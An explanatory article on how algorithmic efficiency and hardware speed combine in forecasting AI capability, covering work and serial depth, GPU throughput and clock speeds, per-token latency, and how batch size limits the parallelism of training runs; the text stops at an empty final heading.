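# Algorithmic efficiency and hardware speed in estimating the growth of AI capability

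## Operations, steps and speed

Algorithmic efficiency is the capability an AI system reaches per unit of computation, and hardware speed is the rate at which chips perform that computation. Anyone estimating when machines will reach a given level of ability has to estimate both, because a gain in one can substitute for a gain in the other. A method that needs a tenth of the arithmetic has roughly the same effect as using ten times as many chips. The equivalence is only rough because some operations cannot start until others have finished, and adding chips does not shorten that sequence. An estimate therefore needs the number of operations a method takes, the number that must run one after another, and the time the hardware spends on each operation.

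An operation is one elementary act of a machine, such as adding or comparing two numbers. Modern AI systems mostly multiply and add numbers in a format called floating point, so the usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. A task's compute is the total number of operations it uses. FLOP/s is a rate, the number of floating-point operations a machine performs per second. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), a study of how language models improve with size, measures compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the number of operations a machine performs in a full day at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Manufacturers advertise a chip's peak FLOP/s, but a real workload achieves only a fraction of that peak, called its utilisation.

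A language model is a very large formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for each possible next token. Both training and using the model take compute. Training adjusts the parameters on example text, while using the model leaves them fixed and runs the formula to produce answers. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that running the formula uses about 2 FLOP per parameter for every token, one multiplication and one addition. Training also needs a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change and uses about 4 more, for a total of about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. (Both counts leave out some smaller terms, including one that grows with the length of the text the model has in view.) The largest models in the study had about 1.5 billion parameters, so a model of that size needs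 about 3 billion FLOP per token in use. Training it on the study's standard schedule of 250,000 updates, with about half a million tokens each, takes about 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 14 petaflop/s-days.

"Reaching a given capability" has to mean passing some test that stays the same while methods and machines change. For a sorting program, the test is simply whether the list is in order. For a language model, somebody has to choose the test. One option is a fixed error on text the model has not seen. Kaplan and colleagues measure this error with the cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 3, in natural logarithms, means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 5%. Other options are a score on a benchmark (a standard set of questions) or the share of some class of tasks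 that the system completes.

These measures can improve at very different rates. If a task needs a hundred correct actions in a row and errors are independent, a system that is 99% reliable per action completes the task 37% of the time, while one that is 99.9% reliable completes it 90% of the time. A small gain in reliability per action can therefore turn a useless system into a useful one. An estimate of "the compute needed" is meaningless without a specified test.

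### Work and depth

A step is a unit of work that must finish before the next can begin. Each parameter update in training is a step. Generating one token of an answer is also a step, because the model uses that token to produce the next. A step may contain billions of operations, most of them independent of one another, but some always depend on the results of others. The serial depth of a computation is the length of its longest chain of dependent operations.

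Two programs can perform the same number of operations but differ greatly in depth, the length of the longest chain of operations that must run in order. Zadeh and Santucci (2017), in *CME 323*, the notes to a Stanford course on distributed algorithms, illustrate this with two ways of adding a list of numbers. The obvious program adds the numbers one at a time to a running total. Each addition needs the previous total, so a million numbers require a chain of about a million additions, and a second processor would not help. The alternative is to add the numbers in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on until one total remains. This takes the same number of additions, but the depth falls to about 20, the base-2 logarithm of a million. No method that adds two numbers at a time can have a smaller depth. Programmers could once estimate running time from the operation count alone. Zadeh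 and Santucci explain that this stopped working when processor clock speeds levelled off and manufacturers began to add more cores instead.

Computer scientists model running time with four quantities. W is the work, or total number of operations. D is the serial depth, the number of operations in the longest chain that must run in sequence. P is the number of units that can operate in parallel, and t is the time one operation takes. P units can finish at most P operations in each interval t, so the running time is at least Wt/P. It is also at least Dt, because the operations in the longest chain must run one after another. In *Introduction to Algorithms*, Cormen, Leiserson and colleagues (2009) call these bounds the work law and the span law, using "span" to mean depth.

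There is an upper bound too, and it is close to the lower one:

max(Wt/P, Dt) ≤ running time ≤ Wt/P + Dt

The right-hand half is Brent's theorem. Brent proved a slightly tighter version as a lemma in *The Parallel Evaluation of General Arithmetic Expressions* (1974). The operations can be sorted into D layers, so that each operation depends only on results from earlier layers. P units complete a layer of s operations in s/P rounds, rounded up to a whole number. The rounding adds less than one round per layer, so the total is less than W/P + D rounds. This sum is at most twice the larger of W/P and D, so the theorem gives the running time to within a factor of two.

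Brent reached this result by ignoring the time a machine spends fetching data, storing results and passing messages between processors. On real machines this extra time can only make a computation slower, so the lower bound still holds. The upper bound is no longer guaranteed, and a badly organised computation can take far longer than it allows.

Suppose a task needs 10¹⁵ operations with a serial depth of 10⁶, on hardware that takes one nanosecond per operation.

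| Parallel units (P) | Work term (Wt/P) | Depth term (Dt) | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 1 s | 1 ms | 1 to 1.001 s |
| 10⁹ | 1 ms | 1 ms | 1 to 2 ms |
| 10¹⁰ | 0.1 ms | 1 ms | 1 to 1.1 ms |

With a million units, the work takes a second and the depth hardly matters. With ten billion units, the work would take only a tenth of a millisecond, so the millisecond of serial depth would account for most of the running time. Ten thousand times the hardware therefore gives a speedup of only about a thousand, and adding more units would save little time. The two terms are equal when P equals W/D, here a billion. Cormen and colleagues call this ratio the parallelism of the computation and offer a rule of thumb that the speedup is nearly proportional to the number of processors as long as the parallelism is at least ten times that number. Once P is well above W/D, a large further speedup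 requires a shorter chain of serial steps or a smaller t. Halving t, the time per operation, halves both terms, while doubling the number of units halves only the first.

The same arithmetic shows that whether a new method is more efficient can depend on the size of the machine that runs it, so a timing on a small machine may mislead. Cormen and colleagues give an example, with simplified timings, from the chess program ⋆Socrates, which was developed on a machine with 32 processors but meant to run on one with 512. Its developers found a change that cut the time on an important benchmark from 65 seconds to 40 on the smaller machine. The change halved the work from 2,048 seconds to 1,024 but raised the depth from one second to eight. On 512 processors, the original version would take 2,048/512 + 1 = 5 seconds and the changed version 1,024/512 + 8 = 10, so the developers abandoned the change.

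Whoever pays for the machines cares mostly about work, since the bill is roughly the number of processors multiplied by the time they run, while whoever is waiting for the result also cares about depth. Engineers make a related distinction between latency, the time from the start of one step to its result, and throughput, the amount of work finished per second across everything that runs in parallel. If a machine takes 20 milliseconds to produce the next token for a thousand conversations at once, its latency is 20 milliseconds and its throughput is 50,000 tokens per second. Adding a second identical machine doubles the throughput, but each reader still waits 20 milliseconds per token, so an answer of 500 tokens, produced strictly one after another, still takes ten seconds.

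### A better method on a slower machine

Changing the method can matter much more than changing the hardware, and sorting is the standard example. A simple method takes the items in a list one at a time and inserts each into its place among those already sorted. Each new item may have to move past a large part of the items before it, so the number of operations grows as n², where n is the length of the list. Merge sort instead splits the list in half, sorts each half the same way, and merges them. That takes about log₂ n rounds of merging with about n operations in each, or about n log₂ n in total.

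Consider the case where a fast machine runs the first method at a billion operations per second and a machine a thousand times slower runs the second. For a million items, the first method needs 10¹² operations, which take about 1,000 seconds. The second needs about 2 × 10⁷, which take about 20 seconds on the slower machine. The second method uses about 50,000 times fewer operations, which more than makes up for the machine being 1,000 times slower. Constant factors in real programs would shift these times somewhat, but the size of the problem matters more. Below roughly 14,000 items, the fast machine finishes first despite using the worse method.

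In *Algorithm Design Techniques*, a chapter of his book *Programming Pearls*, Jon Bentley compared two algorithms for finding the stretch of a list of n numbers with the largest sum, choosing machines that differed in speed as much as he could manage. He and a colleague wrote the first, whose running time grows as n³, in carefully tuned code for a Cray-1 supercomputer. He ran the second, whose running time grows only as n, in interpreted BASIC on a TRS-80 home microcomputer. The constant factor was six and a half million times smaller on the Cray, yet both programs took about fifty seconds for a list of about 2,500 numbers. For a million numbers, formulas fitted to Bentley's measurements give 5.4 hours on the microcomputer and 95 years on the supercomputer.

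The method also determines how much a faster machine helps. *Faster Computer, or Faster Algorithm?*, a chapter of OpenDSA's online textbook, gives the example of a computer that becomes ten times faster and still runs for one hour. If the number of operations grows in proportion to the problem size n, the computer can now handle a problem ten times larger. If it grows in proportion to n², the problem can be 3.16 times larger (the square root of ten). If it grows in proportion to 2ⁿ, doubling with each additional item, the problem can be only about three items larger. Forecasters therefore cannot always treat hardware growth and algorithmic growth as independent factors and multiply them.

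### Scaling laws

To estimate how many operations a language model needs to reach a given loss, researchers train many models of different sizes and fit a curve, called a scaling law. They can't work out the number from the code, as they can for a sorting algorithm. A common general form is L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Mᵇ, where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and M the number of training tokens. (Many papers write D for the tokens; M avoids a clash with serial depth.) The other letters are fitted constants. E is the loss that remains at any scale, and the other two terms are the extra loss from limited model size and limited data. Kaplan and colleagues fitted an earlier formula without this floor, though they noted that the curve must flatten eventually. In their fit, the loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.050 when compute is divided optimally between model size and data. Ten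 times the compute therefore lowers the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss would take about a million times the compute. This makes small algorithmic gains valuable, because a method that lowers the loss by 11% at the same compute achieves as much as a tenfold increase in compute. In the general form, a better method changes the constants. If only A and B shrink, the saving in compute is the same factor at every scale, but if the exponents a and b rise, the saving grows as models get larger.

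## What clock speed measures on a chip

The running-time formulas above need t, the time the hardware takes for one operation, which clock speed alone doesn't give. Clock speed is the number of cycles per second of the regular electrical signal that times a chip's circuits. At 1.8 gigahertz (GHz), or 1.8 billion cycles per second, one cycle lasts about 0.56 nanoseconds. A modern AI chip performs hundreds of thousands of operations in each cycle, so its clock speed alone doesn't show how much work it does per second. Clock speed also doesn't show how long a dependent step takes, because a program usually waits many cycles for any particular result.

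### The factors of chip performance

The work a chip does per second is a product of four numbers:

achieved FLOP/s = cycles per second × arithmetic units × FLOP per unit per cycle × utilisation

The first three give the advertised peak. One example is NVIDIA's H100, a GPU (graphics processing unit) released in 2022. Engineers first designed GPUs for video games, and they now do much of the world's AI computation. Most of the H100 consists of copies of a small processor called a streaming multiprocessor, or SM. Each SM contains four tensor cores, circuits specialised for multiplying small blocks of numbers and adding up the results.

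A worked answer on NVIDIA's developer forum, *How to calculate the Tensor Core FP16 performance of H100?*, gives 4,096 FLOP per cycle for one H100 SM working on 16-bit numbers. The faster SXM version of the chip has 132 SMs, which makes 540,672 FLOP per cycle. HMC Tech's *NVIDIA A100 SXM 40GB vs NVIDIA H100 SXM Full Specs*, a page in a hardware database, lists its peak as 989.4 trillion FLOP/s, which implies a clock of 1.83 GHz. This is the "dense" rate; NVIDIA also advertises double that rate for matrices in which half the numbers are zeros in a fixed pattern. The 1.755 GHz clock belongs to a slower version of the H100, the PCIe card, which has 114 SMs and a peak of 756 trillion FLOP/s, so dividing the SXM peak by 1.755 GHz gives a figure that is too high, about 564,000 FLOP per cycle.

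The clock speed itself varies. The PCIe card can reach 1.755 GHz, but its advertised peak performance is based on 1.62 GHz, the maximum when the tensor cores are in use. When Chips and Cheese, a site that tests processors, ran small test programs on the card, the clock sometimes fell to 1.395 GHz, apparently because the card had reached its 350-watt power limit.

### Why clock speeds stopped rising

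For decades, a faster clock was one of the main ways processors improved. Intel's leading PC processor ran at 33 MHz in 1990 and at 3.8 GHz in 2004, growth of about 40% a year. Intel cancelled a planned 4 GHz model that same year. The fastest desktop processors now reach about 6 GHz for short periods, whereas another two decades of growth at the old rate would have brought them to thousands of GHz.

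Heat was the obstacle to raising clock speeds. A circuit uses energy each time it switches, and its power is roughly proportional to C × V² × f, where C is its capacitance (how much charge it takes to switch at a given voltage), V is the voltage and f is the clock speed. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when engineers shrink a transistor and lower its voltage in the same proportion. If every length falls to 0.7 of its old value, C and V also fall to 0.7 of theirs, and the transistor can switch about 1.4 times as fast. Its power becomes 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4, or about half, of what it was. Twice as many transistors fit into the same area, so the heat per square millimetre stays the same. As long as this held, manufacturers could raise the clock speed with each generation without making the chip harder to cool.

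This pattern, known as Dennard scaling, ended in the mid-2000s because the voltage could not keep falling. A transistor turns on above a threshold voltage. Lowering the threshold lets more current leak while the transistor is off, and the leakage grows about tenfold each time the threshold drops by a tenth of a volt or less. If V stays fixed, the same shrink leaves the power of each transistor almost unchanged (0.7 × 1.4), so fitting twice as many transistors into the same area doubles the heat per square millimetre.

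Adding units takes less power than raising the clock speed for the same gain in arithmetic. A higher clock speed generally needs a higher voltage, and if the two rise in proportion, power grows as the cube of the clock speed. Two units at half the speed would then do the same work as one at full speed with a quarter of the power. Real chips save less than this, because the voltage can only fall so far. In NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, the successor to the H100, the B200 runs at a higher clock speed than the B100. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, gives 1,750 trillion 16-bit FLOP/s for the 700-watt B100 and 2,250 trillion for the 1,000-watt B200, so the B200 uses 43% more power to do 29% more arithmetic.

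### What grew instead

The table compares NVIDIA's main data-centre GPUs from 2017 to 2026. Each clock speed is the one at which the chip reaches its peak rate, and all rates are dense. The V100's clock and memory figures come from *H100 white paper*, a summary page. The B200's clock speed is calculated from its peak rate, the 148 SMs counted in Chips and Cheese's *Nvidia’s B200*, and the work its tensor cores do per cycle, which SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B200* says is twice the H100's. NVIDIA lists no clock speed in the specifications of Rubin, its newest GPU, so the table uses an unofficial figure of 2.38 GHz from valley.town's *Vera Rubin Decoded Pt. 2*, a Korean analysis. Calculating Rubin's peak rate from that figure gives the peak NVIDIA published.

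| Chip | Clock (GHz) | 16-bit peak (trillion FLOP/s) | 16-bit FLOP per cycle | Peak in fastest floating-point format (trillion FLOP/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 1.53 | 125 | 82,000 | 125 (16-bit) | 0.9 |
| A100 (2020) | 1.41 | 312 | 221,000 | 312 (16-bit) | 1.6 |
| H100 SXM (2022) | 1.83 | 989 | 541,000 | 1,979 (8-bit) | 3.35 |
| B200 (2024) | about 1.86 | 2,250 | 1.2 million | 9,000 (4-bit) | 8 |
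| Rubin (2026) | about 2.38 | 4,000 | 1.7 million | 35,000 (4-bit) | 19.2 |

Over these nine years, clock speed rose by a factor of about 1.6 and peak 16-bit throughput by a factor of 32. Between the V100 and the A100, clock speed fell while peak throughput rose by a factor of 2.5.

In a white paper published before the H100's clock speed was final, NVIDIA broke down the chip's speedup over the A100. The H100 has 22% more SMs, each SM does twice as much per cycle, an 8-bit number format doubles the rate again, and the clock is about 1.3 times as fast. Together these make the H100 roughly six times as fast, and without the faster clock it would still be almost five times as fast. The breakdown for Rubin looks similar. According to valley.town's analysis, Rubin's 3.5-fold gain in 4-bit arithmetic over the GB200, a version of Blackwell, comes from 1.4 times as many SMs, tensor cores twice as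 wide, and a clock 25% faster.

Specialised hardware accounts for much of the work per cycle. The H100's general-purpose units can perform about 134 trillion FLOP/s in BF16, a common 16-bit format, while its tensor cores can perform 989 trillion. The tensor cores are only useful for multiplying matrices, but matrix multiplication makes up most of a language model's computation.

Lower precision helps because multiplying shorter numbers takes much less circuitry and moving them takes less time. Only programs that tolerate the rounding benefit. From the B200 to Rubin, the 4-bit rate almost quadrupled, while the 16-bit rate almost doubled. For 64-bit arithmetic, which many scientific simulations need, NVIDIA lists 33 trillion FLOP/s for Rubin. HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* points out that this is slower than the four-year-old H100. Hardware has therefore improved 280-fold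 or 32-fold since 2017, depending on how few bits the task can use.

### Performance per dollar

A forecaster usually wants to know how much computing a given budget will buy. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in computing, estimates that AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023 (90% confidence interval: 36% to 66%), which means it doubles every 1.7 years. For each quarter up to the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated the sales of 24 chip models and divided their combined peak performance by inflation-adjusted spending on them. It then fitted an exponential curve to the results.

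It measured performance as operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. Doubling a chip's speed by halving its precision therefore doesn't raise its measured performance. The H100's 16-bit and 8-bit peaks both come to about 15.8 quadrillion bit-operations per second. For work that can switch to shorter numbers, plain FLOP/s per dollar improves by more than 49% a year.

Price-performance rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell. With only one big change of generation in the data, the 49% could easily be an accident of the dates, but a longer comparison suggests that it is not. Epoch AI also calculates that the GB300, a late Blackwell chip, gives about 37 times the performance per dollar that NVIDIA's P100 gave at its launch in 2016. That is also about 49% a year over nine years, though it rests on just two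 chips.

The estimate uses peak rates and the price of the chip alone, excluding the server, network and electricity. Google and Amazon design their own chips, and Epoch AI prices these at roughly what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners, which makes them look cheaper than they would be to an outside buyer. Gains on real workloads can also differ from gains in peak rates. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) reports that early samples of a 72-GPU Rubin system ran the language model DeepSeek R1 with five times the performance per dollar of the equivalent GB200 system. NVIDIA claims a tenfold fall in cost per token for a different model.

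Cheaper computation explains only part of the growth in AI training. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so most of the increase came from using more chips and running them for longer.

### From one cycle to one token

All of these rates describe throughput. Latency has to be worked out from the delays of individual operations, as Ege Erdil does for the A100 in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (2024). The chip's clock runs at 1.41 GHz, but a computation first has to fetch its numbers. A read from the nearest on-chip memory, the first-level cache, takes about 30 cycles, and one from the larger second-level cache takes 200 to 350. With these delays and the overhead of starting a program on the GPU, even the smallest matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds. One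 large enough to come near the chip's peak FLOP/s takes about 100 microseconds.

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer needs the output of the one before. Erdil assumed about 100 layers, each with two multiplications that must run in sequence. This assumes that two parts of each layer run in parallel; otherwise, the number of sequential multiplications would roughly double. Two hundred multiplications at 100 microseconds each take 20 milliseconds, so the model can produce at most 50 tokens per second in a single answer.

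| Event on an A100 | Time | Clock cycles |
|---|---|---|
| One cycle | 0.7 ns | 1 |
| Read from first-level cache | 21 ns | 30 |
| Read from second-level cache | 140–250 ns | 200–350 |
| Smallest matrix multiplication | 4.5 µs | 6,300 |
| Efficient matrix multiplication | 100 µs | 141,000 |
| One token (200 efficient multiplications) | 20 ms | 28 million |

One token thus takes about 28 million cycles, so comparing a chip's clock speed with a neuron's firing rate means comparing two quite different kinds of event. Similar delays also limit training. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) estimate in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* that these delays would rule out a three-month run above about 10³¹ FLOP.

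### Speeds beyond fifty tokens a second

Systems have since far exceeded Erdil's bound. Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 126 layers, so his method gives a limit of about 40 tokens per second. In November 2024 the chip company Cerebras announced a speed of 969, citing measurements by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Llama 4 Maverick, a newer Meta model, has only 48 layers, which raises the limit to roughly 100 tokens per second. In May 2025 NVIDIA announced just over 1,000 for a single user of Maverick on a server with eight B200s, and later that month Cerebras announced about 2,500. These speeds are 10 to 25 times the limit. Both companies again cited Artificial Analysis, but they chose the configurations and publicised the results.

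The mistaken assumption was that every multiplication must use the chip efficiently. At 4.5 microseconds each, 200 multiplications take 0.9 milliseconds, which would allow about 1,100 tokens per second even on Erdil's A100 if the model's weights (its parameters) arrived in time. The 100-microsecond figure reflects the economics of serving many users. To keep the arithmetic units busy, an operator processes tokens from many conversations in one batch, which makes each multiplication larger and slower. A smaller batch gives each user an answer sooner but gets less work out of the chip.

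The weights usually do not arrive in time, because a large model keeps them in memory outside the processor and the chip must read them again for every token. An H100 reads 3.35 terabytes per second, so it needs 21 milliseconds to read the weights of a model with 70 billion parameters stored in one byte each. This limits a single conversation to about 48 tokens per second, which is close to Erdil's figure but has a different cause. Each token requires only about 140 billion FLOP, so the chip runs at less than 1% of its peak arithmetic rate.

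One remedy is to spread the weights over several chips that all read at once. Maverick uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token. At one byte each, a single B200 would need 2.1 milliseconds to read them, while eight would need less than 0.3, plus the time to exchange results. Cerebras instead keeps the weights next to the arithmetic units. It makes one processor out of a whole silicon wafer, with 44 gigabytes of memory on the wafer, and advertises a bandwidth of 21 petabytes per second, more than 2,000 times that of a B200. NVIDIA now sells a similar option alongside its GPUs, built on Groq's designs, which also rely on memory inside the chip. James's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* describes a separate rack of 256 Groq 3 chips in the Rubin product line that speeds up the generation of tokens.

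Software can also produce several tokens in each pass. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all together and keeps those it would have produced itself. NVIDIA used this method for its Maverick result. A system can therefore reach 1,000 tokens per second with fewer than 1,000 consecutive passes through the large model.

A more radical option is to build the chip around a single model. In the discussion under Erdil's essay, an engineer who works on AI chips proposed a separate multiplying unit for every weight. He estimated that a model with 175 billion weights would need about 310,000 times the silicon of an H100. (He counted a multiply-and-add as one FLOP, but it is two, so about 650,000 is closer.) Another commenter objected that the speed of light would limit such a design. A chip with 10¹⁵ such units would cover about two square kilometres, and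 a single clock signal could cross it only about 300,000 times per second. The engineer answered that designers would use thousands of separate chips, each with its own clock. Each clock could then stay fast, but signals between chips would take many cycles, which would add to the time per token.

The start-up Taalas has since built something much smaller along these lines, a chip whose circuits permanently hold the weights of Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. In February 2026 the company claimed that the chip generates about 17,000 tokens per second for a single user. That figure is for a small model that Taalas had compressed to very low precision, and running a different model requires a different chip.

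## Training steps and how far they can run in parallel

Training a model takes many steps in sequence, which limits how much extra chips can shorten a run. Each step starts with a batch of examples from the training data. In the forward pass, the computer runs the model on the batch and measures the loss. In the backward pass, it works back through the layers to calculate the gradient, which gives, for each parameter, how much the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. It then moves each parameter a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss. A setting called the learning rate controls the distance. The next step has to wait for this update because its gradient depends on the updated parameters.

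Much of the work inside a step can run in parallel, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph describe four ways to divide it among chips. A chip can take some of the examples, a piece of each matrix, or some of the layers. In models that send each token to one of several sub-networks, a chip can also take some of those sub-networks. When the layers are divided, one chip can run the early layers on new examples while another runs the later layers on examples that have already been through the early ones. Each example still has to pass through the layers in order, so the serial depth of a run is roughly the number of steps multiplied by the number of operations that must run one after another within each step.

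### How a larger batch replaces several steps

The ideal gradient is the average over all the training data, but calculating it would mean processing everything before each update, so each step estimates it from a batch. Individual examples pull the parameters in different directions, and averaging over B examples divides the variance of the estimate by B. When the batch is small, the estimate is mostly noise, and two consecutive steps achieve about as much as one step that averages both batches and moves twice as far. Combining the batches this way keeps the amount of arithmetic the same but halves the number of sequential steps, so twice as many chips can finish the run in half the time.

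This stops working once the gradient estimate has little noise. Two very large batches give almost the same gradient, so combining them barely improves the direction. Moving further in that direction does not help either, because even a perfect gradient is accurate only near the current parameters.

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked out how quickly the benefit fades. They approximated the loss near the current parameters with a quadratic curve and chose the step length with the best expected result, which gives

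improvement per step = largest possible improvement / (1 + Bnoise/B)

Bnoise, the gradient noise scale, measures how much the gradients of individual examples vary compared with the size of the average gradient. A batch a tenth of this size achieves 9% of the largest possible improvement per step, a batch of this size 50%, and one ten times larger 91%. The first tenfold increase in batch size makes each step 5.5 times as effective, while the second less than doubles its effectiveness.

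### The price of fewer steps

Applied to a whole training run, the same reasoning gives a trade-off between the number of steps S and the number of examples E needed to reach a fixed performance:

(S/Smin − 1)(E/Emin − 1) = 1

E here is the number of examples, not the loss floor in the scaling law above. Smin is the number of steps a run would need with an unlimited batch size, and Emin is the number of examples it would need with very small batches. The critical batch size is Emin/Smin. Since E = B × S, the formula is equivalent to E = Emin + B × Smin and S = Smin + Emin/B. At the critical batch size, a run takes twice the minimum number of steps and examples.

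Suppose Smin is 10,000 steps and Emin is 10¹¹ tokens, so the critical batch size is 10 million tokens.

| Batch size (tokens) | Steps | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 110,000 | 1.1 × 10¹¹ |
| 10 million (critical) | 20,000 | 2 × 10¹¹ |
| 100 million | 11,000 | 1.1 × 10¹² |
| 1 billion | 10,100 | 1.01 × 10¹³ |

For a model of fixed size, compute is proportional to the number of tokens processed. Raising the batch from 1 million to 10 million tokens cuts the steps by 82% but takes 82% more compute. The next tenfold increase cuts the remaining steps by only 45%, from 20,000 to 11,000, and takes 5.5 times the compute. Unlike adding a list of numbers in pairs, which shortened the chain without adding work, shortening the chain in training takes extra work, and the amount rises steeply as the number of steps nears its minimum.

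McCandlish and colleagues tested the formula on image classifiers, a small language model and game-playing systems. They trained each at many batch sizes, tuned the learning rate for each size, and counted the steps and examples needed to reach various levels of performance. The formula fitted most of the results well. Critical batch sizes ranged from about 20 images, for a small network that compressed pictures of house numbers, to at least 10 million observations, for a system that played the video game Dota 2. The Dota figure is the batch size the system's developers were already using, because a full set of test runs would have taken too much computing. The critical batch size typically grew tenfold or more during a run. As a model improves, its average gradient shrinks while the variation between examples stays about the same, so later steps need to average over more examples.

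### What later measurements changed

How the critical batch size grows as runs get larger matters for forecasts. McCandlish and colleagues expected the critical batch size to depend on the loss a model had reached and hardly at all on the model's size. Kaplan and colleagues then fitted a formula that used the loss alone. In *Power Lines*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models and found that the amount of training data is a better predictor. The critical batch size grows roughly as the square root of the number of training tokens, whatever the size of the model. When they plotted it against the loss instead, models of different sizes fell on different lines.

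Bergsma and colleagues compare their result with that of an earlier study by Zhang and colleagues, which was nearly the same despite a different training set-up. Zhang and colleagues' formula for the critical batch size, in tokens, is 22.91 times the number of training tokens to the power 0.47, which gives about 10 million for a run on a trillion tokens. They used a stricter definition of the critical batch size, in which a run needs 20% more data than the minimum instead of 100% more. Under the 2018 formula, that is a fifth of the critical batch size by the older definition, which would be about 50 million for a trillion tokens. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) used Zhang and colleagues' formula to choose batch sizes for runs of 1 to 152 billion tokens, taking off 20% as a safety margin and then rounding down to a power of two.

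If the square-root rule holds, ten times the data allows a batch about three times as large and requires about three times as many steps. Serial depth then grows more slowly than total work, but it still grows.

Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured the critical batch size at different points within a training run. They trained saved copies of two open language models, OLMo 1B and OLMo 7B, for another 2 billion tokens at several batch sizes. They took the critical batch size to be the largest one whose final loss stayed within 0.01 of the loss at smaller sizes. It was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly, and levelled off at around 17 million tokens (4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each). The curves looked similar for both models.

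A lasting plateau would be hard to reconcile with the square-root rule for very long runs, because the critical batch size for a whole run depends on the critical batch sizes at each point during it. However, the 17 million figure is rough. Merrill and colleagues chose the 0.01 tolerance arbitrarily and note that a longer test might have given larger values.

They also found that the gradient noise scale, which the 2018 work proposed as a way to predict the critical batch size with little compute, was too low by several orders of magnitude. Its derivation assumes plain gradient descent, while developers usually train language models with Adam, which adjusts the step length separately for each parameter. The simplified version that researchers normally measure also assumes that the loss curves equally in every direction. Despite this error, the formula for the trade-off between steps and examples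 worked well when Bergsma and colleagues fitted it directly to training results, except at very small batch sizes.

That exception is an error in the 2018 formula. Since E = Emin + B × Smin, the smallest possible batch would always be the most data-efficient. In practice, very small batches do worse. Bergsma and colleagues trained a model with 610 million parameters on the same amount of data at different batch sizes, each time tuning the weight decay, a setting that shrinks the parameters slightly at every update. The loss was 2.579 with 63 sequences per batch, 2.563 with 252 and 2.891 with 8,064. A batch that was too small therefore raised the loss slightly, and by far less than one that was too large.

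Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, proposes a scaling law that allows for this by splitting the usual data term in two:

loss = floor + A/(parameters)ᵃ + B/(batch size)ᵇ + C/(steps)ᶜ

For a fixed amount of data, a larger batch reduces the third term but leaves fewer steps, which increases the fourth, so some intermediate batch size is best. When fitted to a large published set of training runs, the law implies that the best batch size grows as the number of training tokens to the power 0.57. Published exponents range from 0.38 to 0.69. At a trillion training tokens, the best batch size is about 4 million tokens by Schaipp's fit and about 15 million by a formula derived from the work of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Schaipp also points out that his fit has a flaw, because it puts the floor at almost zero, which would mean that a large enough model could predict text perfectly.

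A different problem appears with a newer learning-rate schedule, in which developers raise the rate briefly, hold it constant for most of the run and lower it at the end. In *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to a billion parameters at a constant learning rate, with batches from 64,000 to 7.5 million tokens. Early in the run, smaller batches needed less data to reach a given loss, as the 2018 formula predicts. But later in the run, larger batches needed less. The researchers therefore replaced the formula with a curve that has a best batch size and a minimum one, below which a run never reaches the target loss. Both sizes rise as training proceeds. When the researchers trained a larger model with a batch that grew from 2 million to 6 million tokens, its training loss stayed below that of the same model trained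 with a constant batch of 4 million.

Some of this reversal may arise because Zhou and colleagues used the same learning rate for every batch size. The 2018 formula assumes the rate is tuned separately for each size, and a rate that suits large batches can be too high for small, noisy ones. Still, Schaipp's law also implies a minimum batch size, because the batch term remains however many steps a run takes, and a minimum number of steps, because the steps term remains however large the batch is. Even with these corrections, there is a limit to how far larger batches can shorten a run.

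There is less evidence on whether a better optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into updates) would raise the limit. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) tested a method that keeps the parameters at a fixed overall length. On 10.4 billion training tokens, the best achievable loss changed by no more than 0.001 between batches of 256,000 and 1 million tokens, and by no more than 0.004 at 2 million. The result looks promising because Zhang and colleagues' formula gives a critical batch size of about 1.2 million tokens for that much data, but the test did not compare the method with Adam. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph suggest that second-order methods, which also estimate how the loss curves, might allow much larger batches. They doubt that such methods will ever be practical for the largest models, because calculating the exact curvature takes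 too much computation and estimates of it are unreliable.

### Saving steps without wasting compute

Developers can save some time by increasing the batch size during a run. Merrill and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model starting with a small batch, which they doubled twice as the critical batch size rose. The model reached a slightly better loss than the original run in 43% fewer steps.

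A smaller model trained on more text can use larger batches, because the critical batch size depends on the amount of data and not on the number of parameters. Each of its steps also takes less arithmetic per token. In tests by Bergsma and colleagues using large batches, a model with 266 million parameters and 80 training tokens per parameter needed less compute and less estimated time than one with 610 million parameters and 20 tokens per parameter. The time estimate assumes that the duration of each step grows in proportion to model size. If each step could be split across enough chips that model size no longer affected its duration, training a large model on little text would be fastest, but it would use more compute.

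### The latency barrier

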